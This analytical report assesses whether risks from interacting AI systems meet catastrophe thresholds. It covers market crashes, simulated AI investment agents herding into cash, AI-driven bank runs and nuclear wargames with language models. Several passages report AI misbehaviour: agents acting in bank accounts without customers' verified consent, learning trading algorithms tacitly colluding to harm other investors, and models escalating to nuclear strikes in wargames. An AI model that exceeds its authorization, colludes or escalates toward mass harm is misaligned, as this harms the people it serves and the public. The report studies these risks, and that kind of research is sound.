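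Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that he also admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders on the day of the crash. His fake orders totaled $170 million to $200 million or more and made up 20% to 29% of all displayed sell orders. Terrence Hendershott, a finance professor who gave expert evidence for the CFTC, had also concluded that they contributed to the imbalance, according to *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*.

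Sarao's orders contributed to an imbalance, but Aldrich and colleagues judged it "highly unlikely" that the orders had caused the crash. They examined every E-mini order at millisecond resolution and found little or no relationship between later price movements and imbalances as far from the current price as his orders were. They found the staff report's explanation consistent with the data, but could not rule out that some program had reacted to the fake orders and so prompted others to leave the market. The timing also suggests the orders did not play a large role, since Sarao cancelled them at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest part of the fall began.

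Experts disagreed about whether Sarao's part mattered, even though regulators had unusually complete trading records and a guilty plea. Any rule that depends on who "materially contributed" to a disaster, as California's does, could lead to the same kind of dispute.

### What investors lost for good

At the lowest point of the crash, the market value of investors' holdings had fallen by hundreds of billions of dollars according to Aldrich and colleagues, or by $1 trillion according to a speaker at a Senate hearing two weeks later (*Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, 2010). Either figure would reach OpenAI's threshold for economic damage if a loss that lasts 20 minutes counted.

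The lasting losses were far smaller and fell on people who sold at the bottom and whose trades the exchanges did not cancel. Mary Schapiro, then chairman of the SEC, estimated in *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure* (2010) that the fall had triggered more than $2 billion of individual investors' stop-loss orders. She calculated that if these orders sold at 10% below the day's closing prices, the investors lost over $200 million.

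The trading data in the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) allow a rough check. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors sold about $656 million of securities at prices 10% to 60% below those at 2:40, too small a fall for the exchanges to cancel the trades. Those sellers gave up between $107 million and $210 million. Another $37 billion of securities traded at smaller discounts. If the average discount on those trades was 3%, which is a guess, the sellers gave up a further $1.2 billion.

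The sellers' losses alone could therefore exceed California's figure of $1 billion. But that money went to buyers, so the economy as a whole lost very little. The crash also killed nobody, and no program involved did anything on California's list of conduct, so it was not a catastrophe by any of the thresholds in use.

The crash may also have caused some diffuse harm. Schapiro noted that investors had withdrawn money from stock mutual funds every week since the crash, though they may have had other reasons.

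### Why prices came back

Prices recovered partly because nothing had happened to the companies. An Accenture share gave its owner the same claim on the firm's profits at 2:49 as at 2:46, so anyone who realised this had a reason to buy at the lower price. No similar incentive reverses a failure that destroys something or stops a delivery that somebody needs that day.

The recovery is usually attributed largely to the five-second pause, which is plausible, but the evidence is mostly timing. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of some trades reached the market with growing delays during the fall. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labeled as late, and the recovery started almost immediately. The label may have reassured traders that the odd prices were old. Aldrich and colleagues treat this as preliminary and leave open whether the pause, the label or both brought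 buyers back.

If the pause did work, it helped that the E-mini trades on a single exchange, where one piece of software could stop all trading in it. Shares trade on many venues. According to CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble, orders went to other venues with fewer buyers, and the price kept falling while the E-mini was already rising. AI agents that deal with one another across many companies' systems would be more like the share market than the E-mini.

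People also contributed to the recovery. Those five seconds were too short for anyone to think, but over the next quarter of an hour, staff at trading firms checked their data, found no disaster in the news and started trading again. That evening, officials could also void thousands of trades. Both remedies depended on staff who understood the market well enough to take over from the programs, and on transactions that existed only as ledger entries.

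No large firm failed, and the next morning every firm paid what it owed to the clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee their trades. The time of day probably helped, because clearing houses calculate what each firm owes from prices at the end of trading, and prices had largely recovered by then. If the same plunge had happened at 3:55 p.m., just before trading ended, firms might have owed far more the next morning.

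### October 1987

The crash of 19 October 1987 had a similar loop but no quick recovery. The Dow fell 22.6% that day, and American shares lost about $500 billion in value. The Dow did not return to the previous Friday's level until January 1989.

Many large investors were then using a strategy called portfolio insurance, which relied on computer models to limit losses by selling index futures as prices fell. This selling pushed prices lower, which triggered more selling. A presidential commission led by the banker Nicholas Brady blamed it for much of the crash, though economists have disputed how much. Investors also had real reasons to worry, since interest rates were rising and shares had become very expensive, so there was no obvious price for the market to return to.

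The financial system came under more strain than it did in 2010. The next day, two large brokerages waited hours for about $1.5 billion from the Chicago exchange's clearing house, and the Federal Reserve publicly promised to supply cash to the system. A feedback loop between automated traders therefore won't necessarily be followed by a rebound as quick as the one in 2010.

Yet the 1987 crash doesn't give much support to the opposite view either. The American economy kept growing until 1990. The crash caused half a trillion dollars of paper losses that lasted more than a year, but it did little visible damage outside the financial markets, partly because the Federal Reserve acted quickly and the large firms survived.

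### What circuit breakers can and cannot stop

Regulators introduced market-wide circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large fall, in response to the 1987 crash. The breakers did not trigger on 6 May 2010 because the Dow fell slightly less than 10%, the lowest threshold. Under the rules at the time, a 10% fall after 2:30 p.m. would not have halted trading anyway.

The rules are now stricter. Since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 has stopped trading in all American shares for 15 minutes, unless it comes late in the day, and a 20% fall closes the market until the next morning. The 7% rule would almost certainly have applied in 2010, when a fund that tracks the index traded 8.5% below its previous close. Each share also has a price band, typically 5% either side of its recent average for the largest companies. Exchanges reject trades outside the band, which should prevent a repeat of the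 one-cent trade in Accenture. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

These rules are a good defence against a fall that starts within the market, but they can do little about one with an outside cause. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the market-wide breaker stopped trading on four days within two weeks, and prices kept falling until the 23rd.

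Trading halts can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, price bands triggered nearly 1,300 pauses, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders couldn't tell what a fund was worth while some of the shares it held weren't trading, and several funds fell much further than their holdings. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and dropped it after four days because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. Berman had warned in 2010 that price bands treat only the symptom, and Schapiro called circuit breakers "fail safe mechanisms" that the market should very rarely need.

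A pause helps only if traders return with different intentions, as they did in 2010. AI-based investors running on the same model might all decide to sell during the five-minute pause. A circuit breaker also covers only the exchanges that adopt it, so it would not stop customers, or agents acting for them, from emptying their bank accounts.

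## AI agents that manage savings and bank deposits

Professional firms ran the programs that traded during the 2010 crash. AI agents could do similar work for millions of ordinary savers, watching markets and bank accounts all day and moving money without asking first. Many of these agents would run on the same few models, so they might all sell shares, or withdraw deposits from the same bank, within minutes of one another.

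Most of this has yet to happen. In *Agents of change*, a speech given in June, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She also said that this could change quickly, and that agents responding in the same way to the same trigger could amplify a market fall. The most detailed estimate of the size of that effect comes from a simulation.

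### A simulated market with AI advisers

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, modelled a stock market in which AI agents manage part of the public's savings. Kohli, an independent researcher, did not use real language models. Each simulated agent follows rules that cover four steps:

1. It forms a view of 20 large American shares. Part of the view is common to all AI models, part is specific to one provider's model, and part reflects the client. The agent also expects recent trends to continue.
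2. It shifts the client's portfolio slightly towards the shares it favours. It updates this choice only when the client talks to it, which clients do more often after big market moves.
3. It checks the client's risk every day. Half of the agents cut their shareholdings when prices become volatile, and 30% halve them when the client's savings have fallen 15% from their peak.
4. It trades at once.

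The background price movements come from 8,312 days of real returns between 1990 and 2022, which Kohli reshuffled in blocks of about 20 days. The agents' trades also move prices. Kohli assumes this effect grows with the square root of the amount traded, as researchers have found in real markets, so four times as much selling pushes the price down twice as far. The simulated market also has a circuit breaker at 7%.

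Kohli based the providers' market shares on worldwide chatbot usage in September 2026, when the largest provider had 80.5%. Nobody knows what share of the stock market agents will manage, so Kohli tried values from 1% to 15%.

The main measure is the five-day fall that the agents themselves cause, at the level exceeded only 1% of the time. It was 62 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) when agents held 1% of the market, 141 when they held 5% and 216 when they held 15%. These tail losses rise roughly with the square root of the agents' share, as expected from the assumption about price effects. The estimates are noisy, since another set of runs gave 195 basis points for the 5% case.

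Kohli then compared the agents with a traditional robo-adviser, software that invests by fixed rules. The robo-adviser used the same views but reviewed each client only once every 21 trading days, with different clients on different days. Tail losses were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large with the agents as with the robo-adviser. At a 5% share, the ratio was 1.82, with a margin of 0.79 either way, so the true difference could be small.

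Ordinary volatility barely changed, from 19.5% a year without agents to 19.7% with agents holding 15% of the market, so a regulator who watched only volatility would probably miss the risk.

### Why millions of customers can count as two

Kohli calculated that, however many customers the agents serve, their average view varies as much as the average view of about 2.0 independent investors, because averaging removes the disagreements between people but not the errors they share.

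Suppose *N* agents each hold a view with a variance of 1, and the average correlation between any two views is *r*. The variance of their average view is (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)/*N*. If *n* agents were fully independent, it would be 1/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent decision-makers:

*n* = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

As *N* grows, this approaches 1/*r*. The remaining step is to find *r*.

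Two randomly chosen customers have a 0.66 probability of using the same provider, which is the sum of the squared market shares. Kohli assumes that 40% of the variation in views comes from customers' own circumstances and the other 60% from the model, so the views of two customers of the same provider have a correlation of 0.6. Customers of different providers share only what their models have in common. Kohli sets this at 48% of the model's portion, based on work by Jillian Ross and colleagues at MIT, which gives a correlation of 0.6 × 0.48, or 0.288. The average correlation is therefore 0.66 × 0.6 + 0.34 × 0.288, or about 0.494, and 1/0.494 is about 2.0.

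Ten customers are equivalent to 1.8 independent investors, and adding a million more raises that number only to 2. Even an unlimited number of tiny providers would raise it only to 3.5. The assumption about customers matters more. If 80% of the variation came from customers' own circumstances, the effective number would be about six, which is still very small for a market of millions.

### What makes the agents sell together

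Kohli found that the shared models don't cause the market-wide selling. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones changed tail losses by 0.2%, with a margin of 5% either way. When agents acted more boldly on their views, tail losses were 144 basis points with a single provider for everyone, compared with 205 with fully independent views.

An agent that dislikes one share usually sells it to buy another, so shared views push individual shares up and down without taking much money out of the market. The whole market falls only if the agents move into cash together. The daily risk checks make them do this because each agent measures the same volatility with the same formula and sells on the same day. Portfolio insurance worked in a similar way in 1987, without language models.

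Three safeguards aimed at this automation reduced tail losses:

- Spreading each trade over five days cut them by 24%.
- Giving different agents different risk limits and formulas cut them by 52%.
- Capping the agents' total trading on days when it became unusually heavy cut them by 35%.

Together, the safeguards cut tail losses by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients. The reduction stayed between 59% and 70% when Kohli varied the assumptions in 14 ways. Adding random noise to each agent's views, one way to try to make agents less alike, slightly increased tail losses and cost clients money.

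The number of providers does matter when one model goes wrong. Kohli fed agents falsely pessimistic information for five days, as a hacked news source might. The market fell by up to 105 basis points when the false information reached only the dominant provider's customers, compared with 19 basis points when it reached only the customers of one of ten equal providers.

Kohli's agents follow fixed rules, whereas agents that learn from experience can affect one another in subtler ways. In a 2025 working paper on AI-powered trading, the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated speculators that learn by trial and error which trades are profitable. Each speculator has private information about an asset's value. The speculators learned to trade on this information less aggressively than competing traders would be expected to, and made larger profits, without communicating or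 being told to collude.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji describe two ways trading algorithms can learn to avoid aggressive trading. When there is little other trading to obscure prices, an algorithm can infer from them that a rival has traded too aggressively, and it learns to respond in kind, which makes the rival's move unprofitable. When prices are noisy, an algorithm that loses money on an aggressive trade through bad luck is less likely to try it again. All the algorithms learn with the same bias, so they all become too cautious. Prices become less accurate, which harms other investors. The harm is spread widely and could last for years without causing a crash.

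### What the agents would have added to past crashes

Kohli also replayed seven real market falls with agents holding 10% of the market. This table covers an equally weighted index of the 20 shares, and a negative number means the lowest point was less deep.

| Market fall | Without agents | Added by agents (percentage points) | Added by agents with the three safeguards (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
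| 1998, hedge fund crisis | 25.3% | 2.53 | 0.67 |
| 2000–01, dot-com crash | 26.3% | 1.09 | −0.38 |
| 2008, financial crisis | 67.8% | −1.48 | −1.11 |
| 2011, euro crisis | 18.8% | 1.78 | 0.31 |
| 2018, volatility shocks | 23.2% | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| 2020, COVID-19 | 39.7% | 8.58 | 2.52 |
| 2022, bear market | 17.8% | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The agents deepened the fast crash of 2020 by 858 basis points, but real share prices recovered from that crash within about six months. In the slower decline of 2008, which accompanied a long economic slump, the agents sold early and bought back as volatility eased, before prices reached their lowest point. As a result, they did not deepen that decline.

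The World Bank valued American listed companies at about $34 trillion at the end of 2019. If the whole market had fallen by the same extra 8.58% as Kohli's 20 shares, the additional loss would have been about $2.9 trillion. Kohli's margin of error gives a range of $2.5 trillion to $3.3 trillion.

Agents would have needed to manage $3.4 trillion to hold 10% of that market. According to Kohli, one of the largest digital advice platforms today reports $344.6 billion under advice. Reaching $3.4 trillion would take about ten platforms of that size, all investing only in American shares.

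The model is also a poor guide to how long such a loss would last, because Kohli assumes that prices recover. In the model, other investors absorb 5% of the outstanding imbalance each trading day. The effect on prices is proportional to the square root of that imbalance, so it takes about 27 trading days to halve once the agents stop selling, if volatility stays the same.

The results were much worse in a variation where Kohli let other investors withdraw when the market became volatile, so that each day's trades could move prices up to three times as much as usual. The agents' effect on prices then grew without limit in one of three simulated economies, though all three stayed stable with the safeguards. Three runs are very few, but buyers did withdraw in 2010, so this may be the most important result for judging the risk of catastrophe.

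### Whether a paper loss is damage

A paper loss is a fall in the market value of assets. It may reverse, and it destroys nothing physical. If paper losses counted as economic damage, $2.9 trillion would be more than ten times the minimum for OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars.

But many ordinary days would cross the threshold too. A 1% fall in a market worth $34 trillion is a loss of $340 billion, and American shares fall by at least 1% on dozens of days in a rough year. A definition that counted each of those days as a catastrophe would be useless for deciding which risks to prepare for. "Economic damage" makes more sense if it means losses that outlast the fall, such as goods and services that the economy never produces.

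Under what is probably the more natural reading of California's law, a share that has lost half its price is not damaged property, because the owner still holds the same claim on the same company. A lawyer could argue that it is, and would have a better argument if the owner had sold at the lowest price, although the buyer gained whatever the seller gave up. Either way, the conduct the law lists does not include an agent selling shares to reduce a client's risk.

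A market fall therefore has to cause some further harm, such as a drop in spending, before it clearly counts as a catastrophe. The economists Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek estimate that American households cut their yearly spending by about 3 cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose. If a loss of $2.9 trillion lasted a full year, spending would fall by about $90 billion, which is below OpenAI's threshold.

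Debt can make the harm much larger. Investors who bought shares with borrowed money may have to sell when prices fall, and their lenders lose money if the sales don't cover the loans. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Boris Vujčić, vice president of the European Central Bank, warned in November that withdrawals from funds and forced sales could deepen a fall in prices when portfolios are concentrated or leveraged. Vujčić was discussing funds that invest in AI, but forced selling works the same way in funds that AI agents manage.

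The greatest danger is that banks fail, because companies with no connection to the stock market may then be unable to borrow. The dot-com crash destroyed trillions of dollars of share value, but few banks failed and the American recession was mild. In 2008, the losses reached the banks. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the crisis cost the United States between $6 trillion and $14 trillion in output. A banking crisis that cost one-twentieth of the lower estimate, or $300 billion, would meet OpenAI's threshold without counting paper losses.

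The evidence on whether the recession after 2008 increased deaths is mixed. Aaron Reeves, Martin McKee and David Stuckler estimated in 2014 that it led to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America. But Amy Finkelstein and colleagues found in 2024 that it lowered overall death rates in the United States, partly by reducing air pollution. The effects in poor countries may have been worse. Jed Friedman and Norbert Schady estimated that the crisis caused 28,000 to 50,000 additional infant deaths in sub-Saharan Africa in 2009, although they inferred this from the usual relationship between income and infant mortality.

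These estimates suggest that a severe financial crisis could kill thousands of people. But the deaths would be spread over continents and years, and nobody could say which ones the crisis caused, so they would be hard to count as a single incident under any framework that requires one.

### A bank run in minutes

Kohli's simulation contains no banks. In a speech on 16 November, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, Barr (2026), a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, described how agents could threaten banks directly. An agent could notice that another bank pays more interest, or that its client's bank looks unsafe, and move the money immediately. Barr said the result might be "runs that unfold in minutes". Charles (2026) quotes the passage at length in *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*.

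A bank run is dangerous because a bank lends out or invests most of the money that customers deposit. If too many customers withdraw at once, the bank has to sell assets quickly and at a loss, which gives the remaining customers a reason to withdraw too.

People can already withdraw their deposits from a bank very quickly. On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds. Customers withdrew about $42 billion the next day, roughly a quarter of its deposits, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. California's banking regulator closed it that morning. By comparison, customers withdrew about $17 billion from Washington Mutual over ten days before it failed in 2008.

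Silicon Valley Bank was unusually vulnerable. More than 90% of its deposits were above the $250,000 limit for deposit insurance, and many belonged to technology start-ups that shared the same investors and heard the same advice. In effect, a small number of people decided for thousands of companies to withdraw their money. AI agents would therefore add less to the danger than the phrase "runs in minutes" suggests. They might shorten a run from a day to ten minutes and make ordinary depositors withdraw together, as those start-ups did.

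The second change could matter more. As an invented example, suppose a bank has a million customers with equal deposits, and each has a 1% chance of withdrawing everything on a given day. If they decide independently, the bank loses almost exactly 1% of its deposits that day. If their agents instead act as two equal, independent blocs, each with a 1% chance of withdrawing, the average outflow is the same, but the bank has about a 2% chance each day of losing at least half its deposits.

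Even so, money that leaves one bank normally goes to another, much as Kohli's agents moved money from one share to another. Shared models may therefore endanger individual banks more than the banking system. A system-wide crisis would require agents, or the people who own the money, to lose confidence in many banks at once.

Deposit insurance should also reduce the danger, since an insured customer has little reason to flee an unsafe bank. But insurance doesn't stop an agent from moving money to earn a higher interest rate, so a bank that depends on customers not bothering to switch could lose much of its funding even without a panic.

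Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make a mass withdrawal by agents unlikely any time soon. Both are good reasons for doubt today, but agents are partly meant to overcome their owners' inertia. Some agents are already testing the technical hurdles. Barr also said major banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts when the banks could not verify that the customers had agreed.

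### Lending, halting and the role of regulators

So far, the case for catastrophe rests on simulations and warnings. EconoTimes reported that Barr acknowledged generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. Some official concern about AI is also about risks other than interacting agents. In the Federal Reserve's latest survey, 87% of contacts named AI as a risk to the financial system, but Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) lists the worries as cyberattacks, complicated financing and disappointing profits at AI companies.

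Central banks also have strong tools for containing a crisis. They can lend a sound bank cash against its bonds and loans, so that it doesn't have to sell them cheaply. Two days after Silicon Valley Bank closed, the US government guaranteed all its deposits and the Federal Reserve offered other banks emergency loans on generous terms. Two more sizeable banks, Signature and First Republic, also failed that spring, but the American economy grew that year. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation first estimated that Silicon Valley Bank's failure would cost its insurance fund about $20 billion. That is 20 times the $1 billion threshold in California's law and a tenth of $200 billion, the lowest figure that fits OpenAI's threshold.

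Emergency lending might be too slow for a run by AI agents. Silicon Valley Bank had pledged too little collateral to the Federal Reserve in advance and could not transfer enough in time, even though its run lasted more than a day. Officials then had a weekend to design the rescue. In a ten-minute run, a bank could use only the loans it had already arranged. Banks can fix this weakness by arranging enough loans beforehand, and regulators can require them to.

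Breeden raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a market collapse. Halting withdrawals does more harm than halting trades, because people need their money to pay rent and wages. Delaying agents' large transfers by a few hours would be milder. Barr called for strict authentication, explicit consent for specific actions and technical limits on what agents can do, and these would slow a run as well as prevent fraud.

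Financial regulators regard all this as their responsibility. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected a parliamentary committee's description of the Bank of England's approach to AI as "wait and see". Reuters reported in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) that the Bank was planning to test whether agents would herd and so amplify sell-offs. By June, the Bank was working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding.

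In her June speech, Breeden said the Bank's rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described this as a potential shift after the Bank had insisted for years that its existing rules were enough.

Kohli's results mostly support leaving the problem to regulators. The three safeguards concern how investment platforms set risk limits and carry out trades, which a model's developer does not normally control. Kohli also used 240 simulated economies to test which information best predicts later tail losses. An index based on the agents' total trading, public prices and an estimate of how far trades move those prices explained 56% of the variation in economies held back for testing, while the concentration of providers explained none. Only a regulator could readily collect the total trading figures this index needs.

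Developers would still need to notice and fix faults in a popular model that gives false information or falls under an attacker's control, because they are best placed to do so. They may also influence the risk rules. If a million people ask the same model when to sell, and most get the answer "after a 15% loss", the developer will have synchronised their selling even though no platform chose to. A developer could check for this by asking its model the question a few thousand times and measuring how much the answers vary.

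## AI advisers to rival states in simulated nuclear crises

A nuclear strike on a city would clearly count as a catastrophe even if it caused no further harm, unlike a market crash. The Hiroshima bomb killed somewhere between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of 1945. That is far above OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths, and the harm was neither diffuse nor recoverable. Of the three objections to including interaction risks, only the one about speculation applies. It remains uncertain how likely AI advisers are to help start a nuclear war, and how much of that risk would exist without them.

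Most of the evidence comes from wargames, which are simulated conflicts played in turns. Researchers have had large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders or their advisers.

### How advice on both sides could lead to war

Escalation is a sequence in which each side answers the other's move with a stronger one. It can happen even if neither side wants a war. Suppose two nuclear-armed states, A and B, both consult AI advisers during a border crisis:

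1. A's early-warning system wrongly reports that B is preparing its missiles.
2. A's adviser recommends spreading bombers across many airfields so that a surprise attack can't destroy them all. The move is defensive, but it looks like preparation for an attack.
3. B's adviser expects A to escalate, reads the move that way and recommends a higher alert. To A, this seems to confirm the false report.
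4. Both advisers warn that whoever strikes second may lose most of its weapons, so waiting seems more dangerous at every step.
5. Each adviser updates its assessment within seconds, and each leader feels pressure to decide before the other does.

Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes a false alarm in September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system was wrong.

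The economist Thomas Schelling described this mutual fear of surprise attack in 1960, and a simple calculation shows how much the outcome depends on the advisers. Suppose a state would lose twice as much by being struck first as by striking first. Striking first then looks like the smaller expected loss once the state puts the chance of an attack above 50%. The false report from a faulty sensor raises A's estimate from zero to 10%. If each adviser raises its own estimate by *g* points for every point the other side's rises, B's estimate goes up by 10*g* points, A's by a further 10*g*², and so on. A's estimate ends up at 10/(1 − *g*²)%. If *g* is 0.5, it settles at about 13%. If *g* is 0.9, it reaches 53%, and A's adviser recommends a first strike.

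An adviser could also break the loop by pointing out that B's alert is probably a reaction to A's. Chatham House notes that AI in early-warning systems might give leaders more time to decide but could also produce false alarms. Slovic and Lin (2026) are more worried, arguing in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could amplify leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information.

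### Eight simulated nations

Most later work refers back to an experiment by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They simulated two weeks of relations between eight fictional nations, all run by copies of the same language model. Each day, every agent wrote its private reasoning and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. A separate model then described the consequences. Each simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times from each starting point.

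All five models escalated early, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. They also built up their armed forces even when nobody had attacked. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 used them in 0.21% of its actions in the peaceful scenario, but with eight nations acting every day, this came to about 1.2 nuclear strikes per simulation.

GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without training to follow instructions and avoid harm, produced the most alarming results. About 7% of its actions were nuclear. Its written reasoning for one attack was that many countries have nuclear weapons, followed by "We have it! Let's use it." A player choosing at random would pick any given action 3.7% of the time, so the 7% may reflect confusion as much as aggression.

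The scoring also makes the models look somewhat more aggressive than they were. Rivera and colleagues gave each de-escalating action −2 points, military posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60. An agent that made one peace offer and held one military exercise would score 2, which counts as escalation. GPT-4 averaged 9.78 in the peaceful scenario without taking any violent action. Counts of violent and nuclear actions are easier to interpret than the average score, though the scale is defensible because one nuclear strike outweighs many peace offers.

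Another complication is that a language model described the results of each day's actions. *Position* (Matlin, 2026) lists "escalation-through-adjudication" among five ways such wargames can fail. If the model acting as referee describes a minor border incident as a humiliation, the players may respond to that wording more than to one another.

### Payne's crisis games

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, used stronger models and a more detailed game in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). In each game, two models drawn from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led opposing fictional nuclear powers inspired by the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

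On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at the same time and had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's capital and cities. Each nuclear-level move had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more severe than the model had chosen, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

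At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic attack, the kind aimed at cities. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme move and an accident turned it into all-out war. Payne's main text attributes both cases to accidents, though a few footnotes describe them as GPT-5.2's own choices. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or withdrawal. When one side made a nuclear-level move, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

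The opponent seems to have mattered a great deal. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. When GPT-5.2 played Claude in the same scenario, the game escalated to a nuclear attack on a military base in one side's homeland. Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities within 16 turns. These are single games, but they show why testing a model only against itself could be misleading.

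GPT-5.2 also escalated more under deadlines, using tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one 20-turn game, it repeatedly acted with more restraint than it signalled, and on turn 19 Gemini predicted another conventional move. GPT-5.2 instead chose multiple tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident escalated into all-out war.

Gemini's mistake was to expect too little aggression, whereas the advisers to A and B expected too much. Payne found both kinds of error. On average, though, Gemini overestimated its opponents' moves by 55 points on a scale up to 1,000, while GPT-5.2 underestimated them by 43 and Claude showed almost no consistent bias. The games therefore only partly support the idea that AI advisers escalate because each expects the other to.

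### What the rules rewarded

Payne's rules gave both sides strong reasons to escalate. The side that made the more aggressive move generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, so a side that conceded while its opponent pressed on would generally lose territory. A large enough territorial lead won the game. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but deaths did not count in deciding the winner.

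One rule rewarded nuclear use directly. Threats of strategic attack had only the territorial effect of a much lower-level threat until someone used a nuclear weapon, after which they had their full effect. Payne did this to separate empty threats from credible ones, but it meant that a small nuclear strike made later threats more valuable. The models never saw the numbers behind their options, but they saw the results of every turn.

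Some of the scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, the models read that the side that struck first would "likely survive and dominate" and that failing to act first meant certain destruction. A model that launches after reading this may simply be acting on the premises it was given.

Payne's best reply is that the models behaved very differently under the same rules, so the rules can't explain everything. Payne also acknowledges that the scenarios are artificial and that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding. Payne writes in the blog post *Shall we play a game?* (2026) that the aim was to learn both what the models decided and why. The games are better suited to that than to estimating how often a real crisis would turn nuclear.

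### Games in which the models held back

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, got a very different result. They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states and let them set their own goals and describe their moves freely. The players avoided war, but they did carry out nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when that side received an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

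League and Dawson suggest that the escalation in earlier studies came more from the goals of the games than from the models. They acknowledge that they can't rule out other explanations, because they ran each version only a few times. They propose running a few hundred games with a single model, varying the goals and the format of the moves separately.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers a rival explanation. Language models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which discusses threats and resolve far more than accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials usually express their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would learn to take the threats too seriously. If this is right, advisers from different developers could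 share the same bias, because they learned from many of the same texts.

The two explanations are compatible, and neither removes the risk. Governments have goals in a crisis, and could plausibly instruct an AI adviser to "settle the dispute on our terms". *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes simulations that most often ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining amid severe damage. When nuclear weapons were used, their use was usually limited. This is only partly reassuring, because even limited use could kill thousands of people.

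### Asking one question at a time

The largest recent study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), asked eight models what a government should do in 151 written scenarios, without simulating an opponent. Of these scenarios, 76 were about escalation. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the AI company Scale AI, varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that raised the stakes. They gave every prompt to every model five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

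In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers.

GPT-5.2 took part in both this study and Payne's, so the model version alone can't explain why it rarely recommended a strike in this study but used nuclear weapons in every deadline game in Payne's. Repetition explains part of the gap. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gives two players about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one strike would be 1 − 0.98^31, or about 47%, which is still well below 95%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules, the scenarios and how the players reacted to each other, but nobody has measured these separately.

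The answers also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% of these prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who disliked the first answer might get a different one by asking again.

The country being advised affected the recommendations more than the added sentences did. Averaged across models, 31% of recommendations to North Korea were to threaten or use nuclear weapons, compared with 10% of those to the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that these differences may partly reflect the countries' real policies. For example, in a sample of answers they reviewed by hand, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

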